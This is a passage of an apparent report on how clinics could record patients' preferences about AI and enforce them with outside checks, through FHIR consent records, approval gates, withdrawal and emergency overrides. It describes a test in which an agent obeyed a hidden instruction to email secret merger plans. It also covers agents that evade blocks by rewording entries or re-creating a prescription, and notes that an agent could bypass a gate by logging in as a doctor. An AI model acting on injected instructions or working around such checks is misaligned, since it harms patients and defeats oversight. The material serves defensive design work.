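| **Date and period** | When the patient agreed, and how long the consent lasts |
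| **Source** | The signed form or other original |
| **Regulatory basis and policy** | The law and the general rules behind the consent |
| **Verification** | Whether someone has confirmed it with the patient or family |
| **Decision** | The default, which is either permit or deny |
| **Provision** | The exceptions to the default |

Most of the detail is in the provisions. Each can specify a period, an actor, an action, a purpose, the data's sensitivity, the type of document or record, a medical code, the dates the data covers and particular items in the record. A provision applies only if the request matches every condition in it. If a condition lists several values, matching one is enough.

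A provision can contain further provisions, which alternate between permitting and denying at each level. If the default is deny, the first level permits exceptions, the next denies some of those, and so on. In HL7's example, a patient denies access by default but lets one organisation see her data for three years. Within that permission, she denies use of the data for marketing. She also denies its use for payment, except for claims and accounts.

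### Ruth's preferences in FHIR

Ruth's clinic could write a Consent record limited to her prescriptions, with a default of deny and three exceptions. Suppose someone has asked her about the antidepressant, and she is happy for software to read that she takes it. In simplified form, with a star on whatever the clinic would have to invent, the exceptions are:

| | Permit 1 | Permit 2 | Permit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
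| **Actor** | Clinic's prescribing software | Clinic's prescribing software | Clinic's prescribing software |
| **Action** | Renew* | Change dose* | Access |
| **What it covers** | Hydrochlorothiazide | Hydrochlorothiazide | Test results and medication list, including sertraline |
| **Setting** | Act alone* | Prior review* | – |
| **Period** | One year | One year | One year |

Permit 3 needs no stars because FHIR is good at specifying who may see which data, for what purpose and until when. This solves part of the problem with Ruth's third instruction. The software can read the sertraline entry when it checks whether the diuretic is still safe, without having permission to renew the sertraline.

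The other two columns are harder. Even the drug name doesn't quite fit, because FHIR's code field selects data that contains a given code. Entering "hydrochlorothiazide" there selects records that mention the drug, whereas Ruth's instructions are about decisions to prescribe it.

The table doesn't include her refusal of AI for the antidepressant because the default is already to refuse. Answers alternate between refusing and permitting, so a refusal can't be written directly beneath a default refusal. If the clinic later changed the default to permit, her refusal would be lost without warning. The clinic could add an extra layer to hold her refusal, which is awkward but safer.

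The clinic also couldn't make prior review the default, because FHIR offers only permit and deny.

### What is missing for AI that acts

FHIR codes already distinguish some uses of AI by purpose. *Controlling AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes three codes: MLTRAINING for training a model on data, TREATDS for supporting treatment decisions, and PMTDS for supporting payment decisions. With these, Ruth could let AI help with her treatment but not be trained on her records. However, TREATDS covers both software that suggests a dose and software that changes one.

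The sample action codes don't cover dose changes either. HL7's *Consent Action Codes* (2026) lists five: collect, access, use, disclose and correct. "Correct" means updating a patient's information. If it also covered dose changes, a clinic that used it to let software fix a misspelled drug name could authorise a new dose by accident.

*John Moehrke Consent About AI* (Moehrke, 2026), an experimental guide that HL7 has not endorsed, gives short examples of FHIR records that permit or deny AI. A patient can permit or deny either a purpose, such as treatment decision support, or a particular AI system. Moehrke prefers purposes, because each new model counts as a new system and would need a new entry. Purposes only work if the software states its purpose truthfully each time it requests data, but Moehrke points out that other access to health data already relies on the same trust.

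The drawback of naming systems could be useful for permissions to act alone. If Ruth's permission names version 4 of the renewal software, it no longer applies when version 5 arrives, and her renewals can go back to prior review until someone has tested the new version. For refusals the effect is the reverse, since a ban on version 4 would let version 5 through. A clinic should therefore name the system when a patient permits autonomous action and leave the name out when she refuses it. (It would also have to decide which updates count as a new version, or every small fix would cancel her permission.)

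The three levels of AI autonomy that the AMA uses for billing could be a starting point for recording patients' preferences. Requiring human review before the AI acts corresponds to Level I, but letting it "act alone" could mean either Level II, which must leave time to cancel the action, or Level III, which need not. A patient might well accept one and not the other, so a shared list of settings should list them separately.

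HL7 Austria's draft for Europe, *EU_AIConsent* (2026), is simpler. It adds a mandatory flag showing that the patient was told about AI, alongside the usual permit-or-deny field. The flag would help a clinic show that it had informed Ruth, but neither field separates a recommendation from an action.

Clinics can add their own fields to FHIR, called extensions, so Ruth's clinic could already create a review setting. But another hospital's software can ignore an ordinary extension that it doesn't recognise. If it ignored "prior review", it would read only a plain permit and might change Ruth's dose without human review. FHIR also has modifier extensions, which software must check for because they can alter the meaning of the rest of the record. Any review setting should use a modifier extension, preferably an agreed version that every hospital's software can apply.

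A related format, HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, covers what AI has already done. It requires a label on any data that AI produced or altered. The label alone does not show whether a clinician reviewed the output, but an optional fuller record can. Ruth would need that record to find out whether the clinic had followed her instruction about dose changes.

### The cost of detail

A record with more choices matches a patient's preferences more closely but is harder to fill in and test. If a clinic's record covers twelve kinds of AI action with three settings each, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible profiles. The patient would answer only twelve questions, but the clinic could not check by hand that its software behaves correctly under every profile.

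This is more manageable than it looks, because most faults will probably involve one setting or a clash between two. There are 594 ways to choose two of the twelve actions and a setting for each, and a single test profile covers 66 of them. Asking for separate answers for each drug is a bigger problem, because someone who takes five drugs would face 60 questions, and few people would answer the last 40 very carefully.

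Grouping the actions helps both the patient and the clinic. Four groups, such as paperwork, renewals, dose changes and new treatments, reduce the number of profiles to 81. The groups should be based on what could go wrong, since a group called "medicines" would combine renewals with dose changes. A patient who cares about one action could still take it out of its group. Similarly, the heart patients choosing how to share their data seemed to want detail only where they were worried.

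Every record also needs a rule for whatever the patient didn't mention. According to Moehrke, the older FHIR version R4 does not define what applies when no provision matches, so two hospitals could handle the same omission in opposite ways. Later versions include a default decision for these cases. HL7 also says that a clinic needs a policy for patients who have recorded no consent, and that such policies often allow data to be used only for treatment. That is reasonable for data, but it could be dangerous if a clinic extended the policy to AI, because an AI that changes a dose is also providing treatment.

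Patients could also give their instructions in ordinary words and let a language model fill in the fields. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, cite research in which language models turned plain statements into formal access rules. They warn that a model can misread a patient and produce a correctly formatted rule that doesn't match what the patient meant. For example, "No AI for my depression" could become a ban on reading any record that mentions depression.

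The clinic can guard against this by asking Ruth about specific cases before saving the rule, such as "If the pharmacy runs out of your 25 mg tablets, may the software switch you to two 12.5 mg tablets?" If her answer differs from what the software would do under the rule, the rule is wrong. Asking about cases would work better than showing her the finished record, because few people can read one. After checking with her, the clinic can note that it did so in FHIR's verification field and keep her original words as the source.

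### When two preferences conflict

Suppose Ruth tells the clinic in January that no AI may be involved with her antidepressant, sertraline. In June, before a long trip, she ticks a box that lets AI renew all her tablets. Sertraline is a tablet, so when that prescription runs out, her two preferences conflict over whether AI may renew it.

Most systems deal with this when someone requests the action, by applying a fixed rule. Different rules give different answers:

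| Rule | Who renews the sertraline? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **A refusal wins** | Her doctor | A later, narrower permission never takes effect |
| **The newest wins** | AI | A hasty tick can cancel a considered refusal |
| **The most specific wins** | Her doctor | Sometimes neither preference is more specific |
| **The first listed wins** | It depends on the order | The patient may never see the order |

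When preferences conflict, the most cautious rule is to let a refusal win. An example in HL7's *Data Access Policies* specifies this rule, "deny-overrides", in the record, so that every system receiving the record resolves conflicts the same way. But this rule fails a patient who starts with "no AI for any of my tablets" and later adds "except my blood pressure tablets". If the clinic stores these as two separate preferences, the refusal always wins and she can't relax it.

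Applying the most specific preference resolves both cases. This rule fails if a patient permits AI to renew her blood pressure tablets but forbids it for any drug she has taken for less than a year. A blood pressure tablet she started recently falls under both preferences, and neither is narrower than the other.

In the draft of FHIR R6, if more than one provision applies, the one listed first takes precedence. This should rarely matter within one record, because the alternating structure makes the writer put "not sertraline" inside "all tablets" as an exception. Conflicts are more likely between separate records. HL7 leaves those to local policy, which could be, for example, to follow the most recent record. Under that policy, Ruth's tick in June could override everything she said in January, including her instruction about dose changes.

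None of these rules can show what Ruth meant in June. She may have changed her mind about the antidepressant or just forgotten that it comes as a tablet.

### Catching the conflict before saving it

In March 2026, Muslim and Grégoire proposed checking for conflicts while the patient is still there to answer. Their framework controls clinicians' access to patient records rather than AI actions. Each preference specifies the clinician it applies to, the record or episode of care it covers, and whether it permits or denies access. A new preference starts as a draft and becomes active only if it passes two checks.

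The system first checks a preference against rules that no preference can change. The patient and the clinician who wrote a record always keep access to it, so the system would reject a preference that blocked the clinician. A clinic could also set a rule that the software must be able to read Ruth's whole medication list to renew her prescriptions. If she tried to forbid that, she would learn immediately that her doctor would have to do the renewals, instead of finding out when her tablets ran out.

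The second check compares the draft with every active preference. It finds a conflict if the draft and an active preference apply to the same clinician and target but give opposite answers.

As Muslim and Grégoire define it, this check would miss Ruth's conflict. "My antidepressant" and "all my tablets" are different targets, so both preferences would become active. The final decision depends only on whether some active permission covers the request, so the system would find her permission for all tablets and go ahead instead of taking the cautious option.

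A version for AI actions would have to check for overlap between preferences. The clinic's software could list the drugs that each of Ruth's preferences covers, find sertraline on both lists and show her the question, "Do you want this to include your antidepressant?" It would also have to check again whenever her medicines change, since a new prescription can create a conflict between two old preferences. Doctors prescribe propranolol for both high blood pressure and anxiety, so it could fall under both a permission for blood pressure tablets and a refusal for mental health drugs. Ruth might be at home when a new conflict appears, so her doctor should handle that drug until she answers.

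### How Muslim and Grégoire tested it

The tests were simulations that used artificial records and ran on an ordinary laptop processor. In the first test, the system checked up to 100,000 draft preferences, of which 10% contradicted another preference and 10% were redundant. The average time per preference rose from 1.62 milliseconds with 25,000 drafts to 7.69 milliseconds with 100,000 drafts.

The second test measured whether removing conflicts in advance made later decisions faster. It compared the framework with a conventional system that resolves conflicts at each request. With 10,000 stored preferences, the framework took 4.2–6.3 milliseconds per decision and the conventional system took 7.0–7.8. The gap widened with more preferences: the conventional system sometimes took more than 10–15 milliseconds, while the framework stayed below 7.

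The tests show that checking first adds too little delay for anyone waiting for a prescription to notice, so delay is not a good reason to skip the check. They don't show how many real conflicts the check would catch, because Muslim and Grégoire planted the conflicts themselves and no patients took part.

The framework also has an emergency access design, for when a patient cannot give consent and her restrictions could delay care:

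1. A clinician logs in and identifies the patient by a biometric such as a fingerprint.
2. Medical devices send readings such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen.
3. The system works out from these which emergency the patient is probably having.
4. A fixed list shows which categories of record are relevant to that emergency.
5. A separate authority checks the request and issues a digital pass, which is limited to those categories and expires.
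6. The clinician receives the relevant records, and the system logs the use of the pass.

The patient's restrictions do not affect what the clinician sees, so her privacy depends on how little the system releases. Muslim and Grégoire simulated six emergencies, including stroke, cardiac arrest and severe allergic reaction. With 500 items in the record, the system released between 7% (low blood sugar) and 22% (trauma) of them. With 1,000 items, it released between 4.5% and 14.6%.

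Those figures measure privacy, and a low figure is good only if the clinician still gets everything she needs. The simulation could not test that, because the fixed list defined what was relevant. Suppose Ruth arrives at a hospital confused because her sodium is dangerously low. None of the readings in step 2 would reveal this, and the system might treat her as a stroke patient. If the list did not connect stroke with depression, the system could withhold the one record showing that she takes sertraline, which may have contributed to her low sodium. A clinician needs a way to ask for more information, and the system needs to log that request too.

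### Where the record lives

The hospital's own record system is the simplest place to keep a preference, and it works even if its outside connection fails. But Ruth might also use another hospital, an online renewal service and two pharmacies, and none of them would have a record of what she told the first hospital.

A shared service, perhaps run by a regional health information exchange, would solve this. Under HL7's *Scalable Consent Management*, a hospital's record system or a patient portal collects the consent and files it with a separate consent service. *Privacy Consent on FHIR (PCF)*, from another standards body, IHE, also uses separate systems to record, store and apply consent. Muslim and Grégoire assume one trusted central system, which avoids conflicting copies, but a fault or break-in there affects every patient.

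Ruth could also keep the record on her phone, where she could see and change it at any time. But a renewal system may need the record when her battery is flat, when she has lost the phone, or when she is unconscious. The phone is probably better as a way to view and edit a record that a shared service holds.

When several systems hold copies, the copies can disagree. If Ruth withdraws her permission for automated renewals on Monday and an online service is still using last month's copy on Tuesday, it will renew her tablets against her wishes. HL7 warns about this risk and requires systems that keep copies to subscribe to changes, so that the consent service notifies them of a withdrawal. A system that cannot subscribe should fetch a fresh copy when it needs one. Even with a subscription, a short gap remains between the withdrawal and the notice.

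FHIR lets a clinic update a consent either by editing the existing record or by creating a new one and marking the old one inactive. HL7 doesn't recommend one method over the other. If a pharmacy receives the new record but not the notice that the old one is inactive, it will have two active consents and no sign of which is current.

Some copies are incomplete on purpose, because a consent can reveal private information. Anyone who receives a record reading "no AI for my antidepressant" learns that Ruth takes an antidepressant. HL7 accepts that systems often pass on only part of a consent for this reason. A pharmacy's partial copy might therefore omit the restriction that its software should follow. The consent service could avoid this by keeping the full record and answering only the question at hand, such as whether AI may renew this prescription.

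Each record should name the copy that counts if two disagree. Systems that cannot reach that copy should follow the stricter one, which in practice would mean that a clinician does the work until someone resolves the difference. If the stricter copy is out of date, Ruth waits a day for a renewal that software could have done. Wrongly following the looser copy is worse, because the software may change her dose after she has told the clinic not to let it.

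## How a preference is enforced when an AI acts

Ruth's clinic has recorded that a clinician must approve any change to the dose of her blood pressure tablets. The record protects her only if something checks it before a prescription for a new dose reaches the pharmacy and can stop that prescription.

Most of the evidence on such checks comes from outside medicine, from AI agents that handle files, emails and bookings. None of it tests whether an AI system follows a patient's wishes.

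### One dose change, step by step

Suppose Ruth's home blood pressure readings have crept up, and the clinic's AI agent wants to double her hydrochlorothiazide from 25 mg to 50 mg a day. A well-designed system would handle it like this:

1. **Proposal.** The agent submits a request with the patient, the drug, the old dose and the new one. It cannot send a prescription itself.
2. **Classification.** A separate program, the gate, compares the two doses and classes the request as a dose change, whatever the agent called it.
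3. **Lookup.** The gate fetches Ruth's current preference.
4. **Decision.** The gate allows the action, holds it for a clinician or blocks it. Ruth wants prior review of dose changes, so it holds this one.
5. **Review.** A clinician sees both doses, the readings and Ruth's instruction, then approves or rejects the change.
6. **Second check.** If the clinician approves, the gate repeats steps 3 and 4, in case Ruth has changed her mind.
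7. **Action and log.** The gate sends the prescription. It logs the request, the version of the preference it used, its decision and the reviewer's name.

If the agent had asked to renew the tablets at 25 mg, the gate would have allowed it at step 4. If it had asked to renew her sertraline, the gate would have blocked the request and passed it to her doctor.

Several 2026 designs work roughly this way. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) uses the same three answers: allow, require review or deny. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), the system refuses any type of action it doesn't recognise and records the attempt so that an operator can decide what to do. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) comes closest to Ruth's case. Before an agent can prescribe a controlled drug, it must collect signed confirmations from the patient's record, a drug interaction service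 and a licence register. Each confirmation applies only to that request and soon expires. The same design could require a fourth confirmation, that the patient's preference allows the AI to act.

### Why the check sits outside the model

The clinic could add "never change Ruth's dose without approval" to the agent's instructions. The agent would probably follow the instruction most of the time, but nothing would stop it from changing the dose when it didn't.

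Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They asked an agent to summarise a document that contained a hidden instruction to email secret merger plans to an outsider. When the rule against leaking secrets was only in the agent's instructions, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. When a separate program checked each action, the plans were not sent, and the agent could still send a legitimate email. The agent used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and the best current models may well resist such tricks better. But a clinic that relies on a model to follow instructions can't know in advance when it will fail to do so.

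Medical records can mislead an agent without anyone intending it. A letter from another hospital might mention that Ruth "is happy for her tablets to be adjusted", and an agent could take this as permission. The letter would not affect the gate, which uses only her recorded preference.

The gate works only if the agent has no other route to the pharmacy. If the agent can also log in as a doctor and use the ordinary prescribing screen, it can bypass the gate.

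Outside checks also miss violations. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that its own system detected 77.2% of rule violations in a non-medical test, while three others detected 34–40%. Someone also has to write the rules correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends moving enforcement from the model to a program that applies fixed rules, but says that reliably turning plain language into such rules still requires research advances.

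The closest medical test comes from the Charité hospital in Berlin. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, had six AI agents write entries in simulated radiology records, such as whether anyone had told the referring doctor about an urgent finding. They ran 1,638 episodes with three levels of checking before each entry:

| Checks before each entry | Episodes with a serious error |
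|---|---|
| **Ordinary permissions only** | 19.4% |
| **Fixed rules added** | 16.7% |
| **Fixed rules and a second language model added** | 13.2% |

With both kinds of check, about two thirds of the blocks (404 of 595) stopped an entry that was fine. These checks were harder to get right than Ruth's gate because they tested whether the record supported a statement, while comparing 50 mg with 25 mg is simple arithmetic. A gate should therefore be much more reliable on dose changes, though not on an instruction as vague as "no AI for my depression".

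The agents could revise a blocked entry and try again. In 24% of the episodes with at least one correct block, a serious error still got through, for example because the agent removed only the part that had triggered the block. An agent that cannot raise Ruth's dose might try to stop her old prescription and start a "new" one at 50 mg. The wording of a refusal may help prevent this. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around an AI agent, recommends stating who refused and that the action did not happen, because a bare "denied" invites workarounds.

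### What hospitals have so far

Hospitals are giving AI agents more to do. In October 2026 Epic, a major supplier of hospital record systems, launched a feature that lets its agents perform tasks in other companies' apps (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). The company is also considering agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots by four companies in Utah. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

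Hospital record systems already control which staff and programs can open or change a record. But no published account appears to describe a hospital that checks a patient's own preference before each AI action. The closest equivalent is at Doctronic, where patients have the right to ask for a doctor's review but must ask each time. The kind of check Ruth needs exists only in proposals, prototypes and tests on simulated records or non-medical tasks.

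### When nobody reviews a held action

If the gate holds Ruth's dose change on a Friday evening, nobody may be available to review it until Monday. Of the five agent programs that Joshi observed handling approval requests, four waited without any time limit. An unlimited wait is tolerable when the request is to delete a file, but a patient may get worse while her request waits.

*Right to History* (2026) treats a request that times out as a rejection. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) give each held action a deadline and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. The system can refuse the action, refer it to someone else or leave it unresolved, but it never goes ahead just because nobody answered.

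The right choice depends on the patient. Ruth's dose change can expire, as long as she and her doctor both hear about it, because staying on 25 mg for a few more days is unlikely to hurt her. The man with heart failure needs a clinician on duty to take over his request. If nobody is on duty, the gate should immediately send him a message saying so and explaining where to get help. Joshi similarly recommends that an agent running unattended immediately refuse anything that needs approval.

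A hold should also cover as little as possible. If the agent combines Ruth's renewal and dose increase in one request, holding the whole request could leave her without tablets. The gate should let the renewal through at the old dose and hold only the increase.

A late approval can be dangerous too. Suppose Ruth faints on Saturday, and on Monday a doctor approves Friday's proposal without knowing that she fainted. In the design from *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves a snapshot of the request and resumes from that point after approval. This ensures that the agent does what the reviewer approved, but not that the action is still a good idea. In *Faramesh* (2026), approval triggers a new check rather than releasing the action. A clinic could combine the two by keeping the approved dose fixed and checking again for new symptoms, test results and instructions. The second check would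 catch the faint only if somebody had recorded it, so the reviewer should still ring Ruth if the proposal is several days old.

### When the preference changes midway

Ruth might withdraw her permission for automated renewals while one is already under way. Wang and colleagues divide an action into stages: the agent proposes it, the system admits it, prepares it and sends it, and then the recipient either confirms it or doesn't. A withdrawal can stop the renewal completely until the system sends the prescription, if the gate checks the preference again just before sending. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, permission lapses if the relevant rules or context change before the action takes effect.

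Software often receives a temporary credential that lets it act until the credential expires. If the gate checked Ruth's preference only when it issued the credential, the agent could keep acting after she withdrew consent. The design in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* avoids this by checking on every request whether anyone has revoked the agent's permission.

Stopping immediately is not always safest. If the agent has cancelled Ruth's old prescription but hasn't yet sent the new one, stopping leaves her with neither. A clinician should then take over and complete or reverse the change. If the agent has sent the new prescription but the pharmacy hasn't confirmed it, the system should record the prescription's status as unknown, and someone should ring the pharmacy.

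### When one AI hands the task to another

Ruth may have agreed to let her clinic's agent renew her tablets. If that agent passed the task to another company's agent, her permission would not carry over under Haklidir's default.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a related rule with a group of AI agents that answer questions about drug safety. An agent needed approval before looking up official drug labels, and each hand-off required fresh approval. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 trials. With it, they made none, because a blocked agent asked for approval and tried again. Enforcement raised the average time from 59 to 67 seconds, and the agents answered correctly in every trial either way. The process was so quick that the test shows only that software can make agents ask for approval, not that anyone would think carefully before giving it.

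An outside vendor is harder to control. The safest arrangement is that the vendor's agent returns a proposal and the clinic's own gate sends the prescription. That won't work if the vendor prescribes through its own doctors and systems, as Doctronic does. The clinic would then have to send Ruth's restriction with the task and rely on a contract to make the vendor follow it. If the vendor's software can't apply the restriction, the clinic should keep the task in-house.

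### When permitted steps add up

The man with heart failure has agreed that an agent may set his diuretic anywhere from 20 to 60 mg a day. Starting from 20 mg, the agent raises the dose by 10 mg each day from Monday to Thursday. Every dose is within the range, but by Thursday the dose has tripled, which he and his cardiologist may not have foreseen.

A gate that checks each action separately would miss this. The gate needs the history of the agent's actions and a rule such as "hold any increase that would raise the dose by more than 20 mg in a week". The hypothetical traveller on warfarin would need a similar rule that blocks renewals after the agent has postponed a blood test.

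Palumbo and colleagues' system can apply rules like these because it tracks which earlier events may have influenced each action. One rule lets an agent read untrusted documents and secret files but blocks it from emailing an outsider once it has read one of each. Such rules can also stop agents from completing ordinary requests. On a set of office, banking and travel tasks, agents completed 83.7% of ordinary requests without the outside checks, 62.5% with one set of history-based rules and 33.2% with a stricter set. In a clinic, much of the blocked work would go to clinicians.

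### When the AI cannot be switched off for one person

A gate can only stop an action that reaches it as a separate request. Some scanners use machine learning to build the image itself, so there may be no ordinary image to fall back on. A hospital record system may also calculate every patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes as part of one large job, rather than making a separate request for each patient.

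A hospital can often hide the result for one patient, but the software still runs. Hiding Ruth's sepsis score may satisfy her if she objects to AI influencing her care, but not if she objects to software processing her records at all. She would also lose a warning that might save her life. With the scanner, she may have to choose between that machine, an older one elsewhere and no scan.

The hospital should find out which of its systems it can switch off for one patient before it offers patients the choice. If it can't honour a preference, it should say so when the patient asks, because recording a preference and then ignoring it is worse than refusing it. Most of this built-in AI makes recommendations or prepares information for a clinician, so Ruth's instruction about dose changes would be unaffected.

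### Conleash: permissions with limits

Most agent programs offer a crude choice between "allow once" and "always allow". Someone who tires of the first may choose the second, and so permit far more than she meant to. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built Conleash to offer something in between. It sits between an agent and its tools and describes each action in four ways:

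- where the information comes from;
- where it goes;
- whether it is sensitive;
- what the action does, such as read, write or delete.

A permission covers a new action only if the action stays within it on all four. If a user has let an agent read files in one project folder, Conleash lets the agent read another file there but asks her before the agent deletes one. She can choose how widely her answer applies, for example to that file or the whole folder, and Conleash saves it as a rule. She can also state absolute prohibitions in ordinary words, and these override any permission.

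Li and colleagues evaluated it in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| **984 sequences of actions, written largely by a language model** | Right decision on 98.2% of steps |
| **50 real sessions from six software developers** | Caught 278 of 291 actions that went beyond what the user had allowed |
| **16 users** | 15 preferred it to the usual choices |

In the real sessions, "always allow" caught none of the 291. Users chose a lasting permission in 46% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13% with the usual choices, probably because Conleash's lasting permissions had limits.

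Conleash would need changes before it could handle Ruth's tablets. It can't express time limits, so her permission couldn't lapse at her yearly check-up. It correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that users wrote, but failed on ones as vague as "don't touch my photos", and "no AI for my depression" is about as vague. It also uses a language model to describe each action before applying fixed rules, so a wrong description can lead to a wrong decision. A prescription already has separate fields for the drug and the dose, which would avoid much of this problem.

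Letting a patient widen a permission with one tap is also riskier than letting a developer do it. If the agent asked to raise Ruth's dose to 50 mg and offered "allow any dose up to 100 mg" as a shortcut, she could not tell whether that was safe. A clinician should set the outer limit, and Ruth could then choose a narrower permission.

### Anumati: evidence that each action followed the policy

A signed consent form proves that someone agreed to its terms, but not that anyone followed them. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, calls evidence of agreement "proof of acceptance" and evidence that the terms were followed "proof of adherence". Kadaboina had earlier built a system for a consumer technology company that recorded which version of the company's terms each user had accepted. Half the users spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen.

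Anumati is for AI agents that use other agents' services, and it keeps three kinds of record:

1. The service publishes a **policy document**, with a version number and separately labelled clauses.
2. The agent that wants to use the service files a **consent record**. For every clause, it states whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. If it disputes one, it can't use the functions that the clause governs, but it can use the rest.
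3. Before each action, the agent files an **adherence event**, which cites the relevant clause, gives a decision (permit, deny or escalate) and explains the reasoning.

If the policy changes, or if the agent's model, tools or settings change, the agent may have to consent again.

The evaluation is thin and involved no patients or hospitals. Kadaboina checked the design with a program that explores every possible sequence of events within small limits, including up to four adherence events at a time, and found no violations of nine required properties. The code also has 35 automated tests. In a demonstration with two agents, the system denied a request to profile customers' behaviour and permitted a statistical analysis of the same data.

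Anumati's main weakness is that the agent writes its own evidence. The agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then break it, or give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision. Kadaboina acknowledges this and argues that a false record would at least make bad faith easier to prove. For Ruth, a log that the gate writes would be better evidence than the agent's own account.

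Anumati covers a service's terms of use, not a patient's wishes. A clinic could include Ruth's instructions in the policy that an outside agent must accept before sending the clinic prescriptions, but nobody appears to have tried this. Kadaboina also leaves open whether an agent should finish a task already under way when the policy changes. Ruth would face this problem if she withdrew consent halfway through a renewal.

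### What withdrawal cannot undo

Wang and colleagues' design has a rule that revoking permission prevents new actions but doesn't erase commitments already made. They also point out that restoring an earlier copy of a database doesn't reverse anything that has happened in the physical world. For Ruth, the effect of withdrawing would depend on when she did it:

| When Ruth withdraws | What the clinic can still stop | What it cannot undo |
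|---|---|---|
| **The gate is holding the dose change** | The whole change | – |
| **The pharmacy has the prescription** | The supply, if the cancellation arrives in time | – |
| **She has collected the tablets** | Further supplies | The tablets are in her home |
| **She has taken them** | Further doses | Any harm they have done |
| **A vendor has her records** | Further sharing | What the vendor has already seen or passed on |
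| **A developer has trained a model on her data** | Use of her data in later training | What the existing model has learned |

Deleting the developer's stored copy of a patient's records would not change a model already trained on them. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without those records, which few developers would do for one patient.

Changing the AI system's permissions will not stop a patient from taking tablets she has already collected. Someone has to tell her which dose to take and what to do with the rest. When a patient withdraws consent, the system should therefore send a clinician a list of every action in progress or recently completed. The patient should also get a plain message about what has stopped and what hasn't, such as: "We will not renew your tablets automatically again. The renewal we sent this morning may already be at your pharmacy."

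## Overrides in emergencies, incapacity and disagreement

Ruth can stop a renewal because she is awake, understands what she is stopping and has someone to tell. If she is unconscious or confused, or if her doctor thinks she is making a mistake, what should happen is less clear and depends partly on who is overriding whom.

A patient who declines an AI recommendation is simply refusing treatment, so she needs no special right concerning AI. Reversing an AI action is less simple. If software has already raised her dose, Ruth can leave the extra tablet in the box, but she may need a new prescription to get the old strength back. Asking AI to do less is close to refusing treatment, whereas asking it to do more is close to prescribing for herself, so a clinic can reasonably put tighter limits on the second. (Less is not always safer, as anyone who takes insulin knows.)

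A clinician needs the strongest justification for overriding a patient's restriction on AI, because she is using something the patient has refused. Clinicians sometimes also have to switch off AI that a patient has chosen.

### When patients could lock their records

No published study appears to have measured how often clinicians set aside a patient's restriction on AI. The closest evidence concerns access to patient records at a primary care clinic in Indiana in 2013. Patients could hide their electronic records from particular doctors, nurses and other staff. They could hide all their records, those from a period of their lives, or those in any of five sensitive categories, such as mental health. The clinic's live record system applied these choices for several months. A clinician who wanted to see hidden data could click a button labelled "Break Glass", and the researchers told patients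 this before they chose.

*Patient Preferences in Controlling Access to Their Electronic Health Records*, by Schwartz, Caine and colleagues, reports that 45 of 105 patients (43%) restricted someone's access to their record. Nine hid only part of it, and 36 hid all of it from at least one person, including 16 who hid everything from every doctor in the study. This may be partly because hiding everything took a single tick. Schwartz and colleagues also wonder whether some patients who blocked access thought they were granting it.

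*Provider Responses to Patients Controlling Access to their Electronic Health Records* (Tierney, Alpert and colleagues, 2015) reports that 43 patients with hidden data came back during the study, and that clinicians used the "break the glass" button to override the restrictions for six of them (14%). Clinicians used the button 102 times, but 92 of those uses were for patients who were not in the study and had hidden nothing. The clinicians didn't know who was taking part and saw no sign that anything was missing, so they were presumably checking for hidden data.

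The 14% is therefore weak evidence that the restrictions seldom hindered clinicians. A clinician who doesn't know that something is hidden has little reason to look for it, and clinicians opened the records only 126 times over 261 return visits. The system also left free-text reports visible, where a clinician might have found a hidden diagnosis.

Almost all patients (94%) thought it was good for patients to control who sees specific information, and 97% said choosing had made them more comfortable with providers seeing their records, even though most had restricted nothing. But 49% thought hiding information could affect their relationship with a provider. Among clinicians, who had more doubts, 54% agreed that patients should have control, 58% thought restrictions could harm relationships with patients, and 71% felt the quality of care would suffer.

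Some of this probably applies to AI actions too. If a form has a single box for refusing all AI, many patients who object to some uses may tick it and also refuse uses they wouldn't mind. Clinicians should also be able to see any restriction, so they can discuss it with the patient before overriding it.

There is much less need to override restrictions on AI actions than restrictions on access to records. If Ruth hides a test result, her doctor must override the restriction ("break the glass"), repeat the test or do without the result. But if Ruth refuses to let AI change her dose, a doctor who is available to override the refusal can usually choose the dose herself. Overriding a restriction on AI actions is necessary only when no person can do the job safely in the time available.

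### A pump that acts every ten minutes

Automated insulin delivery shows how overrides work when software acts all day. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive, but too much can make their blood glucose fall dangerously low. In a hybrid closed-loop system, a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the insulin dose and a pump delivers it. The algorithm in CamAPS FX, a system developed in Cambridge, adjusts delivery every 8 to 12 minutes. It uses a mathematical model that adapts to the user and has little in common with a chatbot, but its adjustments are autonomous because nobody approves each one. The user still has to request insulin for meals.

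Users of CamAPS FX have several ways to overrule or steer it:

- They can change the glucose level that the algorithm aims for.
- They can press Boost, for example during an illness. The algorithm then gives about 35% more insulin, but keeps responding to the sensor and returns to normal once glucose reaches the target.
- They can press Ease-off, for example before exercise. The algorithm then aims for a higher glucose level and gives less insulin.
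- They can give themselves a manual dose, or turn the automation off.

In *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″* (2024), Royston, Bergford and colleagues analysed a year of data from 7,464 users. Glucose counts as low below 70 mg/dL and high above 180 mg/dL.

| | Boost on | Ease-off on | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical use** | 4.3 times a week, 65 minutes each | 2.4 times a week, 82 minutes each | – |
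| **Average glucose at the start** | 229 mg/dL | 114 mg/dL | – |
| **Time with low glucose** | 0.0% | 7.0% | 2.1% |
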